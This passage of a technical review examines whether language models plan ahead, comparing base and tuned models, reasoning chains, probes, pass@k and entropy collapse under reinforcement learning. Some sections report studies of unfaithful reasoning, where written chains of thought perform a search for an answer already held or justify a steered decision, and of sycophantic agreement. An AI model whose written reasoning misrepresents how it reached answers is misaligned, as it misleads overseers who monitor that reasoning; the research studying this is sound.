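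The experiment shows that the base model could produce the correct formula without further training. It is weaker evidence that the model had planned that formula, because "2" appears in both formulas. Suppressing the minus sign also makes the wrong formula harder to write, so even an improvising model would have to write something else.

In the problem about digits, the base model never sorts. The researchers say it plans towards "max" instead, and that suppressing "sort" in the tuned model reproduces the base model's wrong answer. That wrong program starts with "max", so the "max" feature may just be a preference for the next word. The function's name, find_Max_Num, could also have suggested "max".

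In both problems, the tuned model tends to use a better method than the base model does. There is direct evidence that the better method for the formula was already available before tuning, but the researchers found no sign of the better method for the digits in the base model.

### Six failures, all on planned tasks

The tasks came from a set of 974 problems. Nainani and colleagues kept the ones the tuned model solved, examined the first 60, and could classify 24 of them.

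| How the tuned model solved the task | Tasks | Solved by the tuned model | Solved by the base model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | 13 | 13 | 7 |
| Improvisation | 11 | 11 | 11 |

If the base model's six failures were spread at random over the 24 tasks, the probability that all six would be planned tasks is

C(13, 6) / C(24, 6) = 1,716 / 134,596 = 0.013

This result comes from a one-sided Fisher's exact test and makes chance an unlikely explanation. But the sample is small. If just one of the failures had been on an improvised task, the probability of a pattern at least as uneven would have been about 0.12.

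The tuned model's score is perfect because the researchers chose only tasks that it had solved. This selection excluded any tasks that the base model solved and the tuned model failed, so it exaggerates the tuned model's advantage. It doesn't by itself explain why the base model failed only on planned tasks.

The way the researchers classified the tasks may explain the result. They count a task as planned if subtracting some features stops the model from writing a token it otherwise would have written, so tasks with easily disrupted solutions are more likely to get this label. A base model's weights differ slightly from those of its tuned version, and this difference might disrupt the same solutions. The planned tasks may also be harder. Comparing planned and improvised tasks of equal difficulty would help rule this out. Difficulty could be measured by how often other models of similar size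 solve each task.

The seven successes don't prove that the base model plans either, since it could have solved those tasks by improvising. The researchers ran their search on the base model and report that it still plans "in many cases", but they give no count and describe only the two failures above. Their conclusion that tuning refines planning without creating it is plausible, but it is based mainly on those two examples.

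### Better rhymes after tuning

Maar and colleagues studied many more models, and had both versions of each except Qwen3-32B, which had no base version available. The tuned versions rhymed better than their base versions, and tuning sometimes mattered more than size. The tuned Gemma-3-1B rhymed better than the base versions of the Llama and Qwen models, most of which are several times larger.

The tuned versions also tended to score higher on measures of planning. The researchers took second lines that a model had written without steering and compared its predictions at each token with and without a steering vector for another rhyme. They recorded how often the most likely next token changed, how often the KL divergence between the two predictions exceeded 1, and how early in the line each first happened. The researchers suggest that tuning may boost planning.

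All these measures rise with a model's ability to rhyme. So does the score on the test in which the model fills in a missing last word, because the test includes couplets that didn't rhyme. Suppose the word a model fills in fits the rhyme in 40 per cent of the lines from couplets that rhymed and 10 per cent of the others. A base model that rhymes half the time would score 25 per cent, and a tuned model that rhymes 90 per cent of the time would score 37 per cent. The tuned model would appear to plan better even though both models prepared equally well for the rhymes they produced.

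Maar and colleagues found that the measures were less closely related when they looked only at cases in which the models rhymed reliably. Earlier preparation was no longer associated with better rhyming, and models sometimes used a suitable rhyme before the line should have ended. Comparing base and tuned versions only on such cases would be a fairer test of whether tuning improves planning.

The researchers could rule out differences in how the two versions divide words into tokens, because a base model and its tuned version use the same tokens. The input vectors for rhyming words are also about equally similar in both.

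In Ma and Rui's experiments, steering at the line break worked in the same two models, Gemma-2-9B and Gemma-3-27B, before and after instruction tuning, so tuning evidently wasn't what led them to use rhyme information there. Ma and Rui leave open whether Gemma-3-27B differs from Qwen-3 and Llama 3 because of its architecture or its training. If training is the reason, it is probably the initial training on text, since steering already worked before tuning.

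In question answering, Maar and colleagues gave every model two sample questions with answers, so the base models had a clear pattern to follow. Steering changed the tuned models' answers more than the base models' on neutral questions such as "What large mammal is endangered?", which could lead to either "elephant" or "whale". On questions that strongly suggested one answer, the effect of steering did not clearly differ between base and tuned models. A stronger response to steering doesn't show that the tuned model would have chosen its answer earlier without steering.

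### Articles and verbs in Qwen-3

Hanna and Ameisen ran their two simplest English tasks on the base versions of Qwen-3, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. In the first, the model has to choose "a" or "an" before a noun it hasn't written yet. Base and tuned versions did about equally well on "a", but base versions with 1.7 billion parameters or more were slightly better at producing "an".

In the second task, the model has to choose "is" or "are" before giving the answer to a subtraction, such as the number of dogs left. The base and tuned versions usually got "are" right, but only the larger tuned versions became good at "is". The base models and the smaller tuned models could calculate the number but didn't use it to choose the verb.

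Of all these comparisons, this comes closest to showing that tuning added an ability to plan. But Hanna and Ameisen compared only the models' outputs here and did not trace the base models' circuits. The base models may already have had a weak link from the number to the verb, as the smaller tuned models seemed to have for nouns and articles. The tuned models may also have learned to choose the verb from the two numbers in the prompt, without using a representation of the answer.

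The researchers attribute the mixed results to the training data. Sentences that require "an" are common in ordinary text, while instruction tuning emphasizes arithmetic more. If they are right, tuning strengthens planning only in the kinds of task it covers and can slightly weaken it elsewhere.

### New plans, existing plans or more predictable text

Greater predictability can explain many of the differences that probes find between base and tuned models. *Large Language Models Can Take False First Steps at Inference-time Planning* (2026) shows how much predictability can change without any training. The study tried to predict later tokens from the hidden states of a Llama model and a Qwen model as they generated series of random samples. As each model's own output accumulated in the context, the share of variance that the predictions explained rose to nearly 80 per cent for Llama and close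 to 100 per cent for Qwen. The paper takes this as a sign that the models increasingly stick to a plan, but the text may also have settled into a pattern, which would make it easier to predict with or without a plan. Tuning could have a similar effect by making a model's answers more regular, as Li and colleagues found for Llama 2 Chat.

Interventions are less vulnerable to this problem, but it can still affect the KL measure for couplets. Suppose steering changes a base model's probabilities for two words from 0.6 and 0.4 to 0.4 and 0.6. The most likely word changes, but the divergence is only 0.08. If steering changes a more confident tuned model's probabilities from 0.95 and 0.05 to 0.05 and 0.95, the divergence is 2.65, above the threshold of 1. The tuned model may therefore score higher partly because it is more confident. Confidence doesn't always decide the result, though, since the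 base versions of Gemma 2 had unusually high divergence scores but didn't score higher on the other measures.

Suppressing a minus sign corrected the base model's formula, and more predictable text can't explain why. That result fits better with the idea that tuning favours methods the base model already has. So does the finding that a base model can follow a tuned model's approach once it has the opening words. The line-break results also count against the idea that tuning creates the mechanism for carrying a rhyme forward.

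*Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) found a similar pattern in a different behaviour, a model's tendency to agree with a stated opinion. It compared the attention heads involved in Llama-3.1-8B before and after tuning. Seven of the ten most influential heads in the earlier layers were the same in both versions, as were nine of the ten in the later layers. The tuned model's ten strongest early heads had an average effect of 0.116, compared with 0.051 for the same heads in the base model. Picking the strongest heads in the tuned model exaggerates this difference, but tuning seems to have strengthened a mechanism that was mostly already there. The same could be true of planning, although agreeing with a user doesn't require a model to prepare for a later word.

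The evidence that tuning doesn't create new plans is weaker than it may seem, because Nainani and colleagues again used features built for the base model. Such features often carry over to the tuned version, but they reveal plans the base model already had more easily than plans that tuning created. Features trained separately on each version would give a fairer test.

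## Strategy in the written reasoning of models trained by reinforcement learning

A reasoning model writes a long *chain of thought*, often thousands of tokens, before it gives its answer. Developers train such models by reinforcement learning on checkable tasks or by *distillation*, in which a model learns to imitate another reasoning model's chains. These models can write out their plans, but their hidden states may also encode the answer before the written reasoning reaches it.

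Models may have to write out long strategies because they can plan only a limited number of steps without writing. *The Depth Ceiling* (Xu, 2026) tested how many steps ahead models could learn to plan a path through a graph in a single pass through the network. Small networks trained from scratch managed three steps, fine-tuned versions of GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B managed five, and GPT-5.4 managed seven when given examples in the prompt. If other tasks have similar limits, developers may have to teach longer strategies directly or let the model write them out.

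### Sentences that change the answer

In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) looked for sentences that have an unusually large effect on the rest of a reasoning chain. They studied R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a model distilled from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, on ten mathematics problems that it solved 25 to 75 per cent of the time. For each problem they took one correct and one incorrect chain, averaging 144 sentences. GPT-4o labelled each sentence by its function, such as planning, recalling a fact, computing or expressing doubt (which includes backtracking).

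To measure a sentence's *counterfactual importance*, the researchers sampled 100 endings from just before the sentence and 100 from just after it. In the first set, they kept only endings whose new sentence differed in meaning from the original. They then calculated the KL divergence between the final answers in the two sets. Suppose a problem has only two likely answers, and the model gets it right 40 per cent of the time without a certain sentence and 80 per cent with it. The sentence's importance is

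0.4 · log(0.4 / 0.8) + 0.6 · log(0.6 / 0.2) = 0.38

A sentence that doesn't change the chances of either answer scores zero.

Sentences that planned or expressed doubt had the highest counterfactual importance, above those that computed or recalled facts. Under an older method, which stops the chain after each sentence and makes the model answer at once, sentences that computed changed the answer most. A calculation may supply the answer, but the model would usually have done it anyway once it had chosen how to solve the problem.

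One problem asks how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The model starts by noting that each base-16 digit takes four binary digits, which suggests 20. This is one too many, because the first 6 is 110 in binary and takes only three digits. The model's chance of answering correctly falls steadily until the 13th sentence, where it begins to convert the number to decimal, and then rises sharply. The conversion gives 419,430, which has 19 binary digits. Forcing the model to answer at the 13th sentence would not reveal that sentence's importance, because the model has chosen the conversion but not yet done it.

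These results show that a written strategy can control part of the chain of thought. They are also evidence against the model forming a complete strategy at the start. If it had already chosen the conversion, it should have returned to that method whenever the researchers resampled the 13th sentence. However, they picked problems that the model often failed to solve, so its answers were bound to be undetermined at the start. The model may have a more fixed method for problems it always solves.

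The researchers also found attention heads, which they call *receiver heads*, that focus on a few earlier sentences. These heads attend most to sentences in which the model plans, expresses doubt or checks earlier work. Disabling the 512 most narrowly focused of the model's 1,920 heads reduced its accuracy from 64 to 28 per cent, while disabling 512 mostly different heads from the same layers reduced it to 37 per cent. With 256 heads disabled, the two selections differed by only 4 percentage points. The model therefore seems to use these sentences when it writes later text, but many other heads can perform much of the same function.

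In the distilled model, the most-attended sentences received 1.8 times as much attention from these heads as in the base model. A distilled Llama model with 8 billion parameters showed no such difference, although its planning and doubt sentences again had high counterfactual importance. Both distilled models learned by imitating another model's chains of thought, so the study can't show the effect of reinforcement learning itself.

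### Tokens that look back and tokens that later text returns to

Li, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Illuminates LLM Reasoning*, describe a similar pattern in single tokens, which they call *preplan-and-anchor*. They measured how far back the model looks at each token t, using the 30 per cent or so of attention heads with the shortest average reach:

look-back distance = Σₛ a(t, s) · min(t − s, W)

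Here a(t, s) is the share of attention that token t gives to an earlier token s, and W is the maximum distance counted, for example 10. If a token gives 80 per cent of its attention to the token before it and 20 per cent to a token 30 places back, its look-back distance is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 10 = 2.8. The distance tends to peak at the start of a new phrase, where the researchers say the model prepares its next step. A token is an *anchor* if tokens well after it give it a lot of attention in the attention heads with the longest reach.

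An anchor coincided with or followed a look-back peak 53 per cent of the time, compared with 37 per cent if the peaks were placed at random. The pattern is therefore more common than chance would produce, but it is absent in nearly half of cases. The researchers measured it in Qwen3-4B-Base, a base model, so it doesn't come from fine-tuning. The measurement also doesn't establish the planning implied by the name "preplan", since attention only reaches earlier text. When the model draws on distant context at a given token, it may be preparing for later text, or it may only be using that context to predict the next token.

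To test whether anchors affect what follows, the researchers replaced tokens with other likely candidates in answers to 70 mathematics problems and let the model continue by greedy decoding. They measured the overlap between the old and new continuations by dividing the number of content words they shared by the number that appeared in either. The overlap was 0.53 after changes to the strongest anchors and 0.63 after changes to the weakest. The researchers conclude that anchors govern the model's planning, but the difference is modest, and more than a third of the words differed even after changes to the weakest anchors. Anchors are often definitions or intermediate results, so replacing one may change a fact that the solution needs without changing the strategy.

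Li, Dong and colleagues increased the learning signal by half at selected tokens during reinforcement learning. On Countdown, a puzzle in which the model must combine four numbers to reach a target, accuracy was 52.6 per cent with ordinary training, 55.0 per cent when the signal was strengthened at randomly chosen tokens, 57.7 per cent at high-entropy tokens, and 63.1 per cent at a combination of anchors and the tokens that introduce them. Anchors and their introducing tokens are evidently good places to direct the learning signal, but this does not show that they contain a plan.

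### Learning to carry out steps before learning strategy

In *Emergent Hierarchical Reasoning in LLMs through Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025) propose that models first learn to carry out steps reliably and then to choose between strategies. They followed eight language and vision-language models through training. To identify *planning tokens*, they collected phrases of three to five tokens from successful solutions, grouped those with similar meanings and kept the 20% of groups that appeared in the most solutions. "Let's try a different approach" is a typical planning phrase. All other tokens, including calculations and formatting, count as *execution tokens*.

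Early in training, the models quickly became more confident in their execution tokens. The variety of their planning phrases then rose, along with accuracy and the length of their reasoning chains. The two phases overlapped, and the first was short or missing in models that were already strong.

Wang and colleagues also had GPT-4o sort the models' failures by cause. Strategy errors fell more than other errors, which fits the idea that most of the later improvement is in strategy. But in Qwen2.5-7B-Base, other errors didn't fall at all, which counts against the claim that training improves execution first. They suggest that execution did improve but that a poor strategy still led to a wrong answer.

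The evidence for richer strategies depends on counting phrases. A model that learned more ways to introduce the same method would also appear more varied, and longer chains of thought have more room for uncommon phrases. Unlike Bogdan and colleagues, who replaced sentences, the researchers did not replace planning phrases to see whether the rest of the solution changed.

They instead tested the idea by changing the training. Reinforcement learning makes a token more or less likely according to its *advantage*, which here is the response's reward minus the average for the same problem. For planning tokens, they replaced the advantage A with

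A + 0.2 · |A|

This raised Qwen3-4B-Instruct's accuracy on the AIME 2025 mathematics competition from 60.0 to 65.1 per cent. But Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's results fell on two of six tests and rose by at most 2.1 points on the others.

The formula also encourages models to write planning phrases even when they don't help. It raises an advantage of 1 to 1.2 and an advantage of −1 to −0.8, so a planning phrase that is equally common in good and bad solutions would get an average push of +0.2. The method's success therefore doesn't show that the original training had been improving the models' strategies.

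### Learning when to use a method

Reinforcement learning could teach new ways of reasoning or teach a model when to use those it already has. Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, tried to tell these apart by building a hybrid of a base model and a reasoning model. They first trained a small sparse autoencoder on sentences from the reasoning model's chains, which sorted them into 5 to 15 categories, such as checking a result or setting a subgoal. For each category, they trained a steering vector that makes the base model reason in that way. The hybrid then chooses each token as follows:

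1. Both models predict the next token. If they agree, the hybrid writes it.
2. If they disagree, the autoencoder reads the reasoning model's hidden state to find the category of reasoning it is using.
3. The program adds the vector for that category to the base model's hidden state, and the base model chooses the token.

The table shows the results on 500 competition-style problems for three reasoning models built on the same base model, Qwen2.5-32B.

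| Reasoning model | Training | Base model correct | Hybrid correct | Reasoning model correct | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B | Reinforcement learning | 61.1% | 81.8% | 95.8% | 60% |
| R1-Distill-32B | Distillation | 61.0% | 66.4% | 97.5% | 15% |
| QwQ-32B | Imitation, then reinforcement learning | 60.9% | 66.3% | 98.3% | 14% |

On three mathematics tests, the hybrids closed about 76 per cent of the gap for four models trained by reinforcement learning and 11 per cent for four distilled models. Steering affected only about 5 to 12 per cent of the tokens in the first group. Choosing the category at random reduced the share of the gap closed from about 77 per cent to between 20 and 28 per cent, so the improvement depended on the kind of reasoning, not just on steering.

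Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model when to use methods it already has, while distillation adds new ones. This agrees with the evidence from instruction tuning that the base model often has the better method available. However, the reasoning model runs alongside the base model throughout, and the researchers trained the steering vectors to reproduce the reasoning model's next tokens. The base model can carry out many of the steps when something else chooses them, but this is a weaker ability than reasoning without help. The researchers acknowledge that the low figures for distilled models may reflect poor steering vectors.

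A model that is good at choosing the next kind of step, such as a check after a doubtful result, could build a strategy as it goes, without an outline. The experiment doesn't rule out a longer plan, though, because the choices come from the reasoning model's hidden states, which could already represent later steps.

### Easy questions and hard ones

A model's chain of thought can look like a search for an answer when the model already has one. Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Reasoning Theater* with two large open models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B. They used four-option questions from MMLU-Redux, which mostly tests recall, and GPQA-Diamond, which tests graduate-level science.

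The researchers cut each chain at many points and tried to predict the final answer in three ways. They applied a probe to the hidden states of the chain so far, made the model answer immediately, and had a second language model judge from the text alone whether the chain had indicated an answer. A probe on a single token did little better than guessing, so they used one that could combine information from many tokens.

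On the recall questions, the probe and the forced answers were accurate from the beginning, long before the text indicated an answer. In 215 of 522 responses from DeepSeek-R1, the probe started with at least 90 per cent confidence in the final answer and never fell below that. On a question about what the term "New World Order" had meant, the model wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times, while the probe's confidence hardly changed.

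On the science questions, all three methods began near chance and improved gradually. The researchers compared how quickly the probe and the text-reading model improved along the chain. For DeepSeek-R1, the difference between the two rates was 0.417 on recall questions and only 0.012 on science questions. For GPT-OSS, the differences were 0.435 and 0.227, a weaker contrast. Whether a question is easy also depends on the model. On the recall questions, the final answers of smaller models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 were harder to predict at the start.

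The comparison with the text somewhat exaggerates the gap, because the text-reading model had to withhold its prediction until the chain pointed to an answer. The forced answers are better evidence because they show that the model could often have answered correctly without most of the chain. Stopping the chain once the probe's confidence reached 95 per cent preserved 97 per cent of the accuracy on recall questions and saved 68 per cent of the tokens.

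### A word about to appear

A probe may predict a model's final answer only because it detects the next word. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026) point out in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* that a chain of thought often names several candidate answers, and that the hidden state just before a name must help to produce it. If that name is also the final answer, the probe can predict it even if the model has not yet decided on an answer.

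The test used artificial puzzles with several candidate answers. Just before Qwen3.5-4B first named a wrong candidate, and before it had named the right one, a probe identified the candidate the model was about to name 96.6 per cent of the time. A probe of the same kind identified the final answer only 22.1 per cent of the time, close to the 18.6 per cent expected from guessing. Sixteen tokens before the model named its final answer in the conclusion, the probe still did no better than chance, but one token before, it was right 85.7 per cent of the time. Results for Llama-3.1-8B were similar.

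However, when Qwen3-8B answered MMLU questions with its reasoning mode on, its hidden states gave a much stronger signal for the final answer than for the next candidate. This reverses the puzzle result and supports Boppana and colleagues' finding for easy questions. The reversal may have other causes, because the model, task, positions and type of probe all differed from the puzzle experiment, where the reasoning mode was off.

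Other studies of tasks that need several steps also find little sign of an early decision. In *Why2Speak* (2026), a model had to reason about whether to act or abstain. The researchers measured how well probes separated the two decisions, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Three quarters of the way through the reasoning, the probes still scored between 0.64 and 0.68, about the same as a method that used only the text (0.63). They scored 0.98 at the end, but by then they could have been detecting a conclusion the model had already written.

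*How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (2026) reports that hidden states at the start of a chain of thought predict its length poorly on most tasks. They predicted it well on two tasks where the length follows directly from the length of the input, which a probe can detect even if the model has no plan. They predicted it poorly on a graph task, where the length depends on the path between two nodes. A model could still have chosen a method without knowing how many steps it would take.

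Early hidden states can indicate whether a model will succeed even when they don't contain the answer. In *Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models* (2025), probes on the first few tokens of a reasoning chain predicted whether the solution would be correct, even after the researchers balanced the problems for difficulty. They interpret this as a form of self-assessment. The probes may instead detect whether the model has started with a suitable method, or whether the problem is of a type it handles well.

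### Reasoning that fits an answer

Researchers had doubts about written reasoning before developers began to train it with reinforcement learning. According to Han and colleagues, Turpin and colleagues showed in 2023 that models can write plausible explanations that leave out what led to their answer. Boppana and colleagues report that Chen and colleagues, in *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025), found that reinforcement learning at first made the reasoning more faithful but never made it fully so.

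An answer given in the prompt can also shape a model's written reasoning. *Answer-Centric or Reasoning-Driven?* (2025) varied whether prompts showed the final answer. Performance depended more on seeing the answer than on the reasoning steps in the prompt, and the models wrote coherent reasoning to go with the answer. This shows that a model can write towards an answer it has been given, but most users don't supply one.

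*Therefore I am. I Think* found that probes could predict tool use before the model wrote any reasoning. As a stronger test, it also steered the hidden states along the direction that represents the decision. This reversed the decision in 7 to 79 per cent of cases, depending on the model and the test. The written reasoning then often justified the new decision instead of opposing it.

Of the experiments on long chains, this one comes closest to the fourth rung of the ladder, because an early representation affected both the outcome and the text leading up to it. But the steering may have influenced the reasoning directly, and at the low end of the range it rarely changed the decision. Whether to use a tool is also a yes-or-no choice, and a model can have that kind of conclusion in advance and still improvise the argument for it.

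### "Wait" and "alternatively"

Words such as "wait" or "alternatively" seem to mark where a model changes strategy. They are easy to find in a chain of thought, but they can mark a change without causing it, and a model can also write them without changing strategy.

Boppana and colleagues had a language model label the steps in which DeepSeek-R1 backtracked, reconsidered or had a sudden realisation. On the recall questions, these occurred about 4.5 times per 100 steps in ordinary responses and 2.0 times per 100 in responses where the probe was confident throughout. This suggests that these steps are related to real uncertainty. But a rate about twice as high doesn't support the paper's claim that they occur "almost exclusively" in responses with large shifts in the predicted answer.

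The timing was also inconsistent. For DeepSeek-R1 on recall questions, reconsiderations were twice as common in the ten steps after a shift in the probe's prediction as at other times, as if the text recorded a change that had already happened. This didn't hold for the science questions. For GPT-OSS, reconsiderations tended to come before the shifts, and the results changed considerably with a different window or threshold.

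High entropy doesn't identify changes of strategy either. Wang and colleagues found that most planning tokens were among the 30 per cent of tokens with the highest entropy, but fewer than 10 per cent of high-entropy tokens were planning tokens. A choice between likely words may affect only the phrasing, as with forking tokens in ordinary text.

Bogdan and colleagues' resampling gives more direct evidence. When they resampled a sentence that expressed doubt, the model usually expressed doubt again, so the preceding text had often already made it likely to reconsider, whatever the wording. When they resampled a planning sentence, the model wrote a wider range of sentences in its place, so the preceding text had determined the choice to plan less strongly.

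In one of their chains, the model is asked how many more 4s than 8s a printer needs to number the pages of a 488-page book. Calculating 187 − 98 = 89 made it 24 percentage points more likely to write "Wait, that seems quite a large difference," and that sentence made it 32 points more likely to go through each step again. The correct result is 90; the model had counted 48 fours in the units place instead of 49. It checked its work several times after writing "wait", but still ended with a wrong answer.

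## Conservative and exploratory strategies after reinforcement learning

The claim that reinforcement learning makes a model conservative could concern how much the model explores within one response, how much its methods vary across attempts at the same question, or how much its wording varies. A model that writes "wait" and checks its work is exploring within one response, but it may still use the same method on every attempt, while another model may pick a different method each time and never switch partway through. Two solutions can also use the same method in different words. Each of the usual measures captures only some of these kinds of variation.

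| Measure | What it captures |
|---|---|
| Entropy and branching factor | How many next tokens are plausible, including choices that affect only the wording |
| Shared runs of tokens, such as anchor spans | Similarity of wording between answers |
| Similarity of embeddings (vectors that summarise a text's meaning) | Similarity of content between answers, including a shared subject or format |
| Pass@k | Whether at least one of k separate attempts succeeds |
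| Resampling or labelling the steps of a response | Changes of course within a response |

### Counting successes over many attempts

Most of the debate about reasoning models uses *pass@k*, the chance that at least one of k independent attempts at a problem is correct. If each attempt succeeds with probability p,

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

and the score on a test is the average over its problems. Suppose a conservative model always solves 60 per cent of the problems and never solves the rest, while an exploratory model has a 0.3 chance on every problem.

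| k | Conservative model | Exploratory model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| 3 | 0.60 | 0.66 |
| 8 | 0.60 | 0.94 |

The conservative model is better for someone who wants a single answer, and the exploratory model for someone who can check eight answers and keep a correct one.

In practice p is unknown, so researchers sample n answers, count the c correct ones and estimate pass@k as

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

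Pass@k is the share of all possible sets of k answers that include at least one correct answer. If 3 of 10 answers are correct, 35 of the 120 possible sets of 3 contain no correct answer, so pass@3 is 1 − 35/120 ≈ 0.71.

A high pass@k doesn't show that a model varies its strategy. A model that always used one method and made an error that made the answer wrong in 70 per cent of its attempts would have the same scores as the exploratory model above. Likewise, a fall in pass@k shows that correct solutions to some problems have become too rare to find in k attempts, but not that the model has stopped using a method.

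### Base models that catch up

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared models before and after reinforcement learning on checkable tasks in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models did better with one or a few attempts, but with tens or hundreds of attempts, the base models caught up and usually overtook them. On one set of mathematics problems, a 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 percentage points ahead with 128 attempts per problem.

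The researchers also trained Qwen2.5-7B on 2,000 competition problems and tested it on 821 others:

| Training steps | Pass@1, training problems | Pass@256, training problems | Pass@1, new problems | Pass@256, new problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

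The last 150 steps raised pass@1 on new problems by only 1.2 points and lowered pass@256 by 2.7. Over the whole run, the number of new problems the model could solve in 256 attempts fell by about 43.

Base models do not always do better than their reinforcement-trained versions at large k, although Yue and colleagues say they consistently do. In their own comparison of six reinforcement learning algorithms, all six slightly raised pass@256 on an easier test, from 96.2 per cent to between 96.4 and 97.4. Three of the six also raised it on the new competition problems, by at most 0.6 points. The narrowing is clearest after long training.

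Lucky guesses are also more likely to count as successes when k is large. Answers in the AIME, an American mathematics competition, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 blind guesses would include the right one about 64 per cent of the time. The researchers therefore read the reasoning behind some of the base model's rare successes. After excluding one ambiguous case, they found a valid solution to five of the six hard AIME problems they checked.

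On the 2024 AIME, the base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once, and the trained model solved 19, all of them among the 23. Yue and colleagues conclude that this kind of training makes existing solutions more frequent without adding new ones. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) found the same on easier material. It examined 29 school mathematics problems that a small model got wrong by greedy decoding before training and right afterwards. The untrained model solved all 29 when the researchers sampled 64 answers to each.

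Yue and colleagues tested whether the trained model was narrower only because its token choices were less random. Raising the sampling *temperature* makes the next-token probabilities more even, so they raised it until the trained model's entropy matched the base model's. This helped only slightly, and the base model still did better at large k. Some solutions must therefore have become rarer relative to the others, which a change of temperature can't undo.

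Adding a weak KL penalty left pass@1 about the same but made pass@128 much lower. The formula for the best policy doesn't predict this, since a penalty for moving away from the reference model should help preserve that model's variety. Distillation had the opposite effect to reinforcement learning. A model trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning beat its base model at every k, which agrees with Venhoff and colleagues' finding that distillation adds methods.

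### Training that widens the range

Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, accept that pass@k falls at large k but dispute the conclusion that training adds no new abilities. Their argument begins with how much a small increase in p raises pass@k. The increase is multiplied by

k(1 − p)ᵏ⁻¹

For k = 256, this factor is 256 when p is zero and nearly zero when p is 1/8. Standard training samples about eight answers to each problem. If one of the eight is correct, the model would almost certainly solve the problem in 256 attempts, so further training on it can hardly improve pass@256. That training can still concentrate probability on the solutions the model samples most. The losses in pass@256 presumably appear on other problems, because the same weights produce all the model's answers.

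The researchers tested this by training Qwen2.5-Math-7B only on problems for which all eight sampled answers were wrong. Pass@256 rose above the base model's on harder tests. Training only on problems with more successes tended to reduce pass@256, and the reduction grew with the number of successes. When all the sampled answers are wrong, reinforcement learning can only make them less likely, which directly encourages exploration by moving probability to answers the model has not tried.

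They also tracked problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts. After ordinary training, the model could solve some of these, but it could no longer solve a larger number of problems that it had solved before. Some of these changes must be due to chance, because a model with a 1 in 1,000 chance of solving a problem on each attempt fails all 256 attempts 77 per cent of the time. The experiment that restricted training to unsolved problems is therefore stronger evidence.

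Chen and colleagues then designed a method that gives most weight to problems the model hasn't yet solved. On the 2025 AIME, it raised pass@256 from 53.3 to 63.3 per cent, a gain of three problems out of 30. On two larger tests of intermediate difficulty, pass@1 was slightly lower than with standard training, and the method only kept pass@256 at about the base model's level, so it mostly prevents a loss of range. The experiments used only 7-billion-parameter models and one set of training problems.

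Other studies suggest that the results depend on the choice of task and training problems. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) reports gains at pass@128 only when the initial training on text covered the task lightly and the problems used for reinforcement learning were just beyond what the model could reliably do. Standard mathematics tests often fail the first condition. *MATH-Beyond* (2025) collects problems that base models fail even with many attempts. One model trained by reinforcement learning solved 21 of 99 that its starting model had not. Distilled models did considerably better, though their training differed in other ways too.

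*KARL* (2026) reports the clearest improvement, in a search agent. After three rounds of reinforcement learning, the agent's best result in two attempts was better than the original model's best in 16. Sixteen attempts may be too few to reveal a loss of range, since base models in mathematics often needed tens or hundreds to catch up, but the lead is large enough that narrowing alone is unlikely to explain it.

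Researchers agree less about how training should be ordered and how long it should last. *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025) proposes that training first narrows a model's range and later, if continued, widens it. Longer training did not widen the range in Yue and colleagues' run or in Chen and colleagues' standard run. In Chen's run, pass@256 on two tests fell from 75.2 to 70.6 per cent between the 5th and 20th passes through the data, while pass@1 rose by less than half a point.

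*RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) suggests that narrowing occurs because models have already seen worked solutions to the same problems during supervised fine-tuning. In its experiments, reinforcement learning applied directly to a pre-training checkpoint raised both pass@1 and pass@32. But Yue and colleagues' mathematics models still narrowed, even though they had no supervised fine-tuning either.

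*Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), a survey, describes work in which supervised fine-tuning widens the range of solution paths and reinforcement learning narrows it. In Olmo 3, by contrast, supervised fine-tuning caused most of the loss of variety in the meaning of the model's outputs. Both findings can be true if supervised fine-tuning gives a model new ways to reach correct answers while making its typical answers more alike.

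### Entropy collapse

During reinforcement learning, the average entropy of a model's next-token probabilities often falls close to zero. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, found this *entropy collapse* in every run where they did nothing to prevent it. According to a blog post of the same title (2025), after 200 steps, about a twelfth of the training, entropy had fallen by 73 per cent and the models had made 76 per cent of their eventual improvement.

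The researchers fitted a simple formula to performance R and entropy H:

R = −a · e^H + b

Here a and b are constants estimated from the training run. Since e^H is the branching factor, the formula implies that performance rises linearly as the branching factor falls towards 1. When H reaches zero, the model has no choices left and performance stops at b − a. Cui and colleagues describe this as trading entropy for performance.

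A good fit doesn't show that lower entropy causes better performance. Training that makes correct answers more likely will often both lower entropy and raise accuracy. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) points out that experiments have produced conflicting results about the relationship, and that some researchers have improved models by training them to reduce their entropy.

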